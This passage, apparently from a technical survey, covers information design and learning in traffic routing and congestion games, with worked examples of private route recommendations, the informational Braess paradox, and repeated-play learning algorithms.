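2. A driver with advice to take the wide road can't tell whether there has been an accident. All drivers receive this advice on accident days and half of them on clear days, so the chance of an accident is 2/3. The narrow road would take 2 hours after an accident and half an hour otherwise, or 1.5 hours on average. The driver takes the wide road.

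The average trip takes 60 minutes on accident days and 45 on clear days, the optimum in both cases. The overall average falls from 60 minutes to 52.5. On a clear day, drivers on the wide road would gain by switching, but they don't know that the day is clear. If accidents happened on fewer than a fifth of days, the advice would fail, because drivers sent to the wide road would have good reason to suspect that the narrow one was clear.

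Economists call the choice of what to reveal information design, or Bayesian persuasion. Das, Kamenica and Mirka worked out the best signals in two small networks, one resembling Pigou's and the other Braess's. A planner could send messages of any kind, but Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025) proved in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* that route recommendations are enough, because for any set of messages there are recommendations that drivers are willing to follow and that produce the same traffic. This planner already knows the state of the roads, so it doesn't have to ask drivers for anything, whereas a mediator who collects their types does.

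Ambrogio and colleagues then asked when recommendations can reach the optimum. One of their examples has two roads. Road A takes 2 hours plus its load, and road B takes either 1.2 or 2.4 hours, with equal probability, plus its load.

| What drivers learn | Share on A when B is slow | Share on A when B is fast | Average trip (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 2.40 |
| The state | 70% | 10% | 2.40 |
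| A private recommendation | 60% | 30% | 2.35 |

Telling drivers everything and telling them nothing give the same average cost, because both roads are in use whatever drivers know, which makes the cost a linear function of their beliefs. The private recommendations reach the optimum, but they lower the average cost by only about 2%.

When delays are linear and the optimum uses every road, the difference between two roads' travel times at the optimum is half the difference between their fixed times. Drivers therefore follow a recommendation if the road it names has the lowest expected fixed time, given that they received it. A driver sent to A believes that B is slow with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 2/3, which makes B's expected fixed time 2 hours, the same as A's, so the driver is indifferent between the roads and willing to obey. If B's fixed time varied any less around its average of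 1.8, the planner couldn't reach the optimum, although private advice would still beat any public announcement.

Two roads with the same expected fixed time always satisfy the condition, but three may not. Suppose an event adds h to the fixed time of road 1 and 1.5h to that of road 2, where h averages zero, and road 3 never changes. At the optimum, road 1 gets more traffic when h is negative. A driver sent to road 1 therefore infers that h is probably negative, which would make road 2 even faster, and switches to it.

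### Knowing more than other drivers

Real drivers differ in how much they know. Suppose that on the same two roads, only some drivers learn each morning whether B is slow. If there are few informed drivers, they all take A when B is slow and B when it is fast. The uninformed drivers split so that the two roads take equally long on average.

| Share of drivers who are informed | Informed driver's average trip | Uninformed driver's average trip | Average over all drivers |
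|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.10 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 15% | 2.18 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| 30% | 2.25 | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| 45% | 2.33 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| 60% or more | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The information saves its first users 0.3 hours. Once 60% of drivers have it, it saves them no time, because enough of them take the better road to make both equally slow. Average travel time across all drivers is lowest when 30% are informed, at 2.355 hours, almost as low as with the best private recommendations. A free app that everybody uses would eliminate this gain.

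*Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* gives exact conditions, based on how many drivers use each information service, for one service to be worth more to a driver than another, the same, or less. A driver can lose by switching to a service with more accurate reports only if the old service also revealed something the new one does not. Otherwise the driver could ignore the extra information and do as well as before, since one driver is too small to change the traffic.

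However, a whole group can lose by learning more. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, study drivers who know different parts of the road map. In their example, two streets, P and Q, lead to a junction, and two others, R and S, lead from there to the destination. A direct road bypasses all four. With load x, P costs x/2, Q costs x + 0.75, R costs 4x/3, S always costs 2 and the direct road costs x. The 3.25 units of traffic in group 1 know Q, R and the direct road. The single unit in group 2 knows P, S and the direct road. When group 1 learns about P, its drivers end up worse off.

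| Route | Traffic before | Cost before | Traffic after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q then R (group 1) | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| P then R (group 1, once it knows P) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| P then S (group 2) | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Direct road (both groups) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Group 1 drivers see a route that costs only 1.5 and start using it. This slows P for group 2, whose drivers switch to the direct road, which group 1 also uses. Everyone's cost rises by 10%, including that of the drivers who gained information.

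This network is series-parallel, so opening a new road to everybody could never have caused such harm. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the informational paradox is impossible, whatever the costs, only in a narrower class of networks. These are chains of one or more blocks, where every route through a block includes a road that no other route through it uses. Parallel roads qualify, but the example does not, because every road on the route from P to R also belongs to another route. The paradox is impossible in any series-parallel network if everybody else already knows the whole map and the group learns all of it.

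They conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice, since few real road networks belong to the narrower class. But the theorem shows only that some costs and some division of knowledge would produce it in the other networks, not how often those conditions occur. The worst-case price of anarchy is no higher when drivers know different roads than when they all know the whole map.

### How hard is it to find the best signal?

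When costs are affine, the 4/3 bound holds in every state, so the average cost under full disclosure is at most 4/3 of the average cost under the best public signal. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm for choosing a public signal can guarantee a better factor on every network unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Their result holds even if everybody makes the same trip and only the fixed parts of the costs are uncertain.

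Griesbach and colleagues point out that the proof needs worst-case networks and roughly as many states as roads. They trace the difficulty to determining which set of roads drivers will use after each signal. If the planner has a list of the possible sets, it can reserve one signal for each set and choose how often to send that signal in each state. The conditions for drivers to use exactly those roads become linear when multiplied by the signal's probability, so a linear program can find the best frequencies.

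The list can be exponentially long, even with two states, but on a simplified map of Sioux Falls it had at most a few dozen entries. For parallel roads with a fixed number of states and of groups of drivers, the whole method runs in polynomial time. When the volume of traffic is uncertain and has only two possible values, Griesbach and colleagues can compute a public signal within any chosen percentage of the best one in polynomial time.

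For games with finitely many players, Castiglioni and colleagues relaxed the planner's problem by having players decide whether to follow the recommendations before receiving one, as in a coarse correlated equilibrium. Linear programming then finds the best recommendations if all players have the same options, but the problem is NP-hard otherwise. With a fixed number of parallel roads, Zhou and colleagues showed how to compute the best public and private signals for players who decide after receiving them.

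### Drivers who disagree, and fleets that coordinate

All these schemes rely on drivers knowing how often each state occurs. Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, study parallel roads and look for recommendations that drivers will follow even if their beliefs differ somewhat from the planner's.

The accident example shows how much this lengthens trips. Let p be the share of days on which a driver believes there is an accident, and let w be the share of traffic that the service sends to the wide road on clear days. If there is an accident, following advice to take the wide road saves the driver an hour. On a clear day it wastes w hours, but only a share w of drivers receive the advice then, so the driver obeys if p is at least (1 − p)·w². The optimal share, w = 1/2, requires every driver to believe that p is at least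 20%. If some believe it is only 10%, the service can send at most a third of the traffic to the wide road on clear days, and the average trip rises from 52.5 minutes to 53.3. If some think accidents almost never happen, the service can send hardly anybody there on clear days, and the average approaches 60 minutes, the same as with a public announcement.

Hu and Ferguson prove that this trade-off is general, in that the lowest cost the planner can achieve never falls as the range of beliefs widens. They also prove that the planner always has advice that drivers will follow, which is to recommend the equilibrium for the actual state. Nobody can gain by disobeying it in any state, so drivers obey regardless of their beliefs. If the planner cannot recommend those equilibria, for example because some traffic patterns are off limits, even a slight disagreement may leave no advice that everybody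 will follow.

*Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2026) models a fleet, such as a delivery company's, that shares the roads with independent drivers. The fleet's coordinator minimises the fleet's total travel time, while each independent driver minimises their own. The coordinator and the drivers all receive private messages about the state of the roads.

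In one example, a fleet and a group of individual drivers each make up one unit of traffic. The travel time on the first road is 4 times its load, plus 1 on three days out of four, and on the second road it is 8 times its load. The fleet's coordinator doesn't know which days have the extra delay and sends two thirds of the fleet down the first road every day. Each driver receives one of two unreliable messages. Of those who receive one message, 42% take the first road, compared with 92% of those who receive the other. No driver knows for certain whether there is an extra delay, but the two roads are equally slow either way, because the proportion of drivers who receive each message depends on whether there is one.

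Ambrogio and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if delays are convex in the load, and that it is unique if the delays don't curve too sharply. A planner needs uniqueness to predict how traffic will respond to a signal. Linear delays meet the uniqueness condition. The fourth-power delays that traffic engineers use fail it wherever the fleet could make up two thirds or more of the traffic on a road, so the theorem does not rule out several equilibria there. How to design signals for such mixed traffic is still open.

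## Can repeated play teach players a game they do not know?

Players who know nothing about the cost functions can still reach the lowest possible social cost if they agree beforehand how to explore and how to treat anyone who breaks the agreement. Without an agreement they can approach an equilibrium, but the guarantees are weaker and often allow very slow convergence. Drivers who always take the road that looks best today may never try one that would have saved them time.

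### A plan that nobody gains by leaving

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz study a resource selection game that the same players repeat forever. The players know who is playing, which resources exist and an upper limit on the costs. They also know that costs are positive and never fall as the load on a resource rises. After each round, a player sees what everybody chose but learns only their own cost.

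In repeated play, a strategy is a rule that picks a resource, perhaps at random, based on everything the player has seen so far. Ashlagi and colleagues look for a learning ε-equilibrium. This is a set of rules, one for each player, such that after some number of rounds T, no player could have lowered their average cost by more than ε by changing only their own rule. The same T must work for every game that fits the players' initial knowledge. The players therefore need no prior, and none of them would want to change rules even after learning the true costs.

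Suppose four drivers choose among three roads every morning. Road A costs its load, and roads B and C always cost 4, but the drivers don't know this. The algorithm, called LE-RS, starts with two stages:

1. **Explore together.** On each road, each driver has a turn to travel alone, then with one other driver, and so on up to all four. Everybody needs their own turn because drivers see only their own costs. With n players and K resources this takes n²K rounds, or 48 mornings here.
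2. **Rotate through the best assignment.** Everybody now knows every cost and can work out which assignment has the lowest total, with an agreed rule for breaking ties. Here it puts two drivers on A, at a cost of 2 each, and two on the other roads, at 4 each. The drivers then move round one place every morning, so each of them has an average cost of 3.

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) introduces the "price of learning", which measures how inefficient play is at a given point during learning. If we compute it as the social cost divided by the optimum of 12, it averages about 1.19 over the 48 mornings of exploration and is 1 from then on.

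The best assignment isn't an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because a driver whose turn it is to take B could join the two on A and lower their cost from 4 to 3. LE-RS deters this with a third stage, in which the other drivers punish the deviator by forever playing a pure equilibrium of the game without the deviator. Play in the first two stages is deterministic, so everyone notices a deviation at once.

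The last player to join has a cost at least as high as the highest cost in a pure equilibrium of the full game, so the deviator's cost is at least that high in every later round. A player who keeps to the plan has the average cost of the best assignment, which is at most the average cost in an equilibrium, and so at most the highest. In the example, the other three drivers all take A, and the deviator's cost is 4 on any road. The deviator saves 1 on the first morning and then loses an average of 1 every morning after that.

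### Learning while somebody interferes

A driver who deviates during the exploration stage is harder to punish, because the others don't yet know the costs. The deviator can also spoil a predictable schedule, for example by following a driver who is trying to travel alone.

The other drivers respond to the deviator by randomising. For one of them to learn a road's cost at a load of 3, that driver and one other take the road, and a third tosses a coin to choose between it and the next road. The load is 3 if exactly one of the third driver and the deviator takes the road, which happens half the time whatever the deviator does. To learn a road's cost when no one else is on it, a driver tosses a coin to choose between two roads they haven't yet had to themselves, since the deviator can block only one of them.

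With four drivers and three roads, there are at most 24 such lessons. If they allow 30 attempts at each, the chance that any lesson fails is below one in ten million, but the whole process can take about 770 mornings, or just over two years.

At the end, some drivers may still not know one road's cost to a lone user. They work out the equilibrium as if this cost were zero. If the equilibrium puts a single driver on that road, either that driver soon learns the cost and adjusts, or the deviator keeps joining them. In the second case, the deviator incurs the road's cost at a load of 2, which is at least as high as the cost the punishment would have imposed.

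### What the plan demands

All the players have to see one another's choices in every round, which a navigation service could arrange but ordinary drivers could not. They also need numbered roles, a common schedule and a shared tie-breaking rule before they start. Learning equilibria for more than two players are harder to obtain in other symmetric games, where the known construction, unlike LE-RS, needs a private channel through which any group of players can coordinate.

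The players must be patient too, because the definition is based on averages over many rounds. A driver who is moving away next week has good reason to take A today. The punishment is also permanent, even for a driver who took a wrong turn.

The definition does not require that the punishers want to keep punishing. In the example, if the deviator joins the others on A, all four have a cost of 4 every morning, although they could average 3 by forgiving the deviator and rotating again. LE-RS therefore suits software agents that commit to an algorithm, or people with a strong norm, better than commuters who can renegotiate.

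### Learning from your own costs

Much of the later work requires less of the players, who adjust to their own costs without monitoring one another. The multiplicative weights rule doesn't fit this setting directly, because it needs the cost of every resource, including those the player didn't use.

*Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) studies players who see only the total cost of the set of resources they chose. It measures the gap in each round, the most that any player could have gained by deviating in that round. A player with 20 resources may have more than a million sets to choose from, but has to estimate only 20 numbers, because the cost of a set is the sum of its resources' costs.

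In their decentralised algorithm, each player repeats four steps:

1. Play the same mixed strategy for a block of rounds.
2. Use the costs from those rounds to estimate what each resource would cost, given how the others are playing.
3. Shift some probability towards the set that looks cheapest.
4. Mix in a little random exploration, so that no resource goes untested.

When everybody does this, the players together follow an estimate of the potential downhill. The average gap shrinks like T^(−1/6) over T rounds, or like T^(−1/2) if a central service collects all the players' observations and assigns strategies. Cui and colleagues suggest that the operator of a navigation app would be willing to assign an equilibrium, since drivers would then have no reason to ignore the app's directions.

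A small average gap means that play came close to an equilibrium in at least one round, but not that it stayed close. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* gives a stronger guarantee that covers the current round, but only for symmetric games in which players also see loads.

Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, lets each resource's state change over time depending on its past use, as when crowding makes an accident more likely. Cui and colleagues had introduced these games, but their algorithm needs a central authority. Etesami's players update their strategies after every step, using a single cost of their own, and the game never restarts.

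The next table compares these rates and one from *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023), where players see the cost of each resource they use. The last column omits constants and logarithms.

| Source | Average or current gap | Shrinks like | Increase in rounds for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, central service | Average | T^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning* | Current | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
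| *Semi Bandit Dynamics* | Average | T^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |
| Cui and colleagues, no central service | Average | T^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times |
| Etesami, changing resources | Average | T^(−2/15) | About 30,000,000 times |

These are upper limits on the gap, so actual play may converge faster. In Etesami's case, however, part of the gap may never vanish, because his bound also includes fixed terms, one of which depends on how much a single player's choice can alter the resources' future states.

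*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024) extends this approach to players who learn only the total cost of their choice.

### When the others do not follow the same rule

Convergence results assume that every player uses the same algorithm. With the method in *Semi Bandit Dynamics*, a player's regret still vanishes when opponents do something else. The method in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning* doesn't offer this protection, because it penalizes a player for differing from the group's average, which hurts the player if the group isn't learning.

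Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads whose cost equals the load, and the second driver always takes road A. The first should always take B, at a cost of 1. With a penalty of strength ρ above 1, the algorithm instead settles on taking A with probability 1 − 1/ρ. At ρ = 2, the first driver takes A half the time, and the average cost stays at 1.5 forever. The paper suggests that players track their own regret and permanently drop the penalty once the regret exceeds what they would expect if everyone were following the algorithm.

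Wijewardena and Neely (2025), in *Online Multi-player Resource-Sharing Games with Bandit Feedback*, do not assume that players cooperate. Each resource has a random reward that its users split equally, like the capacity of a radio channel. One player wants the highest average reward they can guarantee whatever the others do.

Suppose two users share two channels worth 10 and 6 on average. A user who always takes the better channel can be sure of only 5, because the other user may take it too. A user who takes it with probability 0.375 expects 5.625 whichever channel the other user picks. The safest strategy therefore uses the worse channel more often.

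The player doesn't know the channels' average rewards at first. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of them, which encourages the player to try channels they know little about. After T rounds, the player's guaranteed average reward is within order log T / √T of the best possible guarantee. Wijewardena and Neely point out that the best possible guarantee also measures how severely the other players could punish someone in a repeated game.

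### Roads that nobody tries

Drivers can often predict how other drivers will behave but don't know the state of the roads. *Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games* (Wu and Amin, 2019) models travellers after a disruption such as a bridge collapse. A public information service announces the probability of each possible network state, and divisible traffic settles into a Wardrop equilibrium given those probabilities. The service then observes the costs, with some random noise, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, but it learns nothing about roads that carried no traffic.

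Beliefs and traffic provably settle down with probability 1. Travellers end up with correct estimates for the roads they use, but may be wrong forever about the others.

*Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games* (Macault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2020) gives an example with two roads in which travellers never learn the game. Road 1 takes x hours at load x. Road 2 takes either x or x + 2 hours, and travellers think both are equally likely, so they expect it to take one hour when empty. If 0.8 units of traffic travel every day, everybody takes road 1, which takes 48 minutes, and nobody tries road 2. If road 2 is actually the fast kind, an even split would take everybody only 24 minutes.

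One busy day would correct the mistake. With 1.2 units of traffic, 0.1 units would use road 2, where the trip would take either six minutes or more than two hours. Macault and colleagues therefore let traffic vary at random from day to day. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of half a unit, it exceeds one unit on about one day in seven, and travellers soon learn the truth. If traffic is always half a unit, random noise in the observed costs does not help, because nobody observes road 2.

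Macault and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success. In strong learning, beliefs converge to the truth. In weak learning, traffic ends up flowing as if travellers knew the truth, although they may remain ignorant of something that doesn't affect their choices. For trips between one origin and one destination, they prove that weak learning occurs if three conditions hold:

- The network is series-parallel.
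- Every road's cost grows without limit as it fills up.
- Traffic sometimes comes as close as we like to the network's capacity.

If total traffic can also take every lower value, players learn a lot about the game. In a series-parallel network, the equilibrium load on a road never falls as total traffic grows, so heavy enough traffic reaches every road.

Heavy traffic can have the opposite effect in Braess's network. Suppose the extra link costs either almost nothing or about 10. Travellers who expect it to cost about 5 never use it, and busy days make it even less attractive because the route across it uses both narrow roads. If they knew the link cost almost nothing, they would use it when traffic was light. Macault and colleagues prove that every network that isn't series-parallel has some costs and capacities for which even weak learning fails, however traffic varies.

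Whether failing to learn can help travellers depends on the network. A road that nobody tries is in effect closed. In a series-parallel network, closing a road can never speed up traffic, so the average cost after learning stops is at least as high as with full information, as Wu and Amin show. In Braess's network, drivers may be better off if they never discover that the connecting link has no delay.

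### Stopping after one bad day

Learning can also fail on a road that travellers do try. In one of Wu and Amin's examples, everybody uses one road and then chooses between two parallel roads. Travellers avoid one of the parallel roads if they think the chance that it is damaged is at least 20%. That road is actually intact, and using it would lower the total cost from 12 to 11.5.

Suppose the players start out thinking there is only a 10% chance that the road is damaged. They try it, and random noise makes the first day's cost very high. An observation that is 2.25 times as likely on a damaged road as on an intact one is enough to raise the chance to 20%. Nobody then uses the road again, so nobody finds out that the first day was a fluke. If they kept using the road, bad luck would do no lasting harm, because later observations would correct their belief.

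Wu and Amin give three conditions, each of which is enough for traffic to reach the equilibrium with full information:

- Whatever roads are in use, the costs on them distinguish the true state from every other.
- The state never affects a road's travel time when it is empty. Travellers then know what an unused road would cost the first driver to try it.
- Every road carries traffic in the full-information equilibrium, whatever the state.

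Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics*, extend the analysis to finitely many players who adjust by best responses while a public information service updates their beliefs. Play converges whenever the same adjustments would converge under fixed beliefs, as they do in potential games if players take turns. Play is certain to reach the same outcome from every starting point only if players hold no false beliefs at any resting point.

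In both models, players care only about their next trip. A driver who tries a doubtful road expects a worse trip, but everyone who comes later benefits, so Wu and Amin suggest sensors, probe vehicles or payments for exploring. LE-RS solves the same problem by assigning players turns to explore and punishing anyone who skips theirs.

### When types change every round

A commuter may also face different people every morning, with different destinations. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, model this with one population for each role in the game. In every round, one member of each population, drawn independently at random, plays the game. Each member has a fixed type and tries to keep their own regret low. They need to know only their own payoff after each round, not how common the other types are.

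The bounds from smoothness carry over to this setting. If every member's regret vanishes, the long-run average outcome is, with probability 1, within the same factor of the optimum as when types are public. One example from Hartline and colleagues is congestion games with linear delays, where the ratio is the usual 5/2, measured against the optimum chosen with knowledge of everyone's types.

In their proof, members choose their actions before that round's players are drawn at random, so in the long run players' types are independent of the strategies in use. Play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the Bayesian game. They then bound the cost of that equilibrium by Roughgarden's method of imagined types, which requires the players' types to be independent of one another. When types are correlated, the bound can fail even if players have low regret. In the game with ten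 shared roads and a hundred private ones, drivers who pick at random from their lists have no regret on average, yet their delay is more than nine times the optimum.

Hartline and colleagues also give an upper limit on how long this takes. For four players with two types and two actions each, the limit is more than 800 billion rounds to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the total payoff falls short of the long-run bound by no more than a tenth of one player's highest payoff. The limit grows with the number of possible strategy profiles, and actual play may settle far sooner.

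The number of types matters less if players can update their plans for all their types at once. Earlier algorithms for approaching a correlated equilibrium needed more rounds when players had more types. Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, run a separate learning rule for each type and get within ε of an equilibrium in at most (log n / ε²)^(O(1/ε)) rounds, where n is the number of actions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of types, but it grows very quickly as ε shrinks. It also leaves out the time a commuter would spend waiting for a rare type to come up.

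This result does not extend to games in which players move in sequence without seeing everything that has happened. Peng and Rubinstein prove that efficient learning algorithms for such games can need a number of rounds that grows almost as fast as a power of the game's size, even to approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof assumes that no algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in polynomial or nearly polynomial time.
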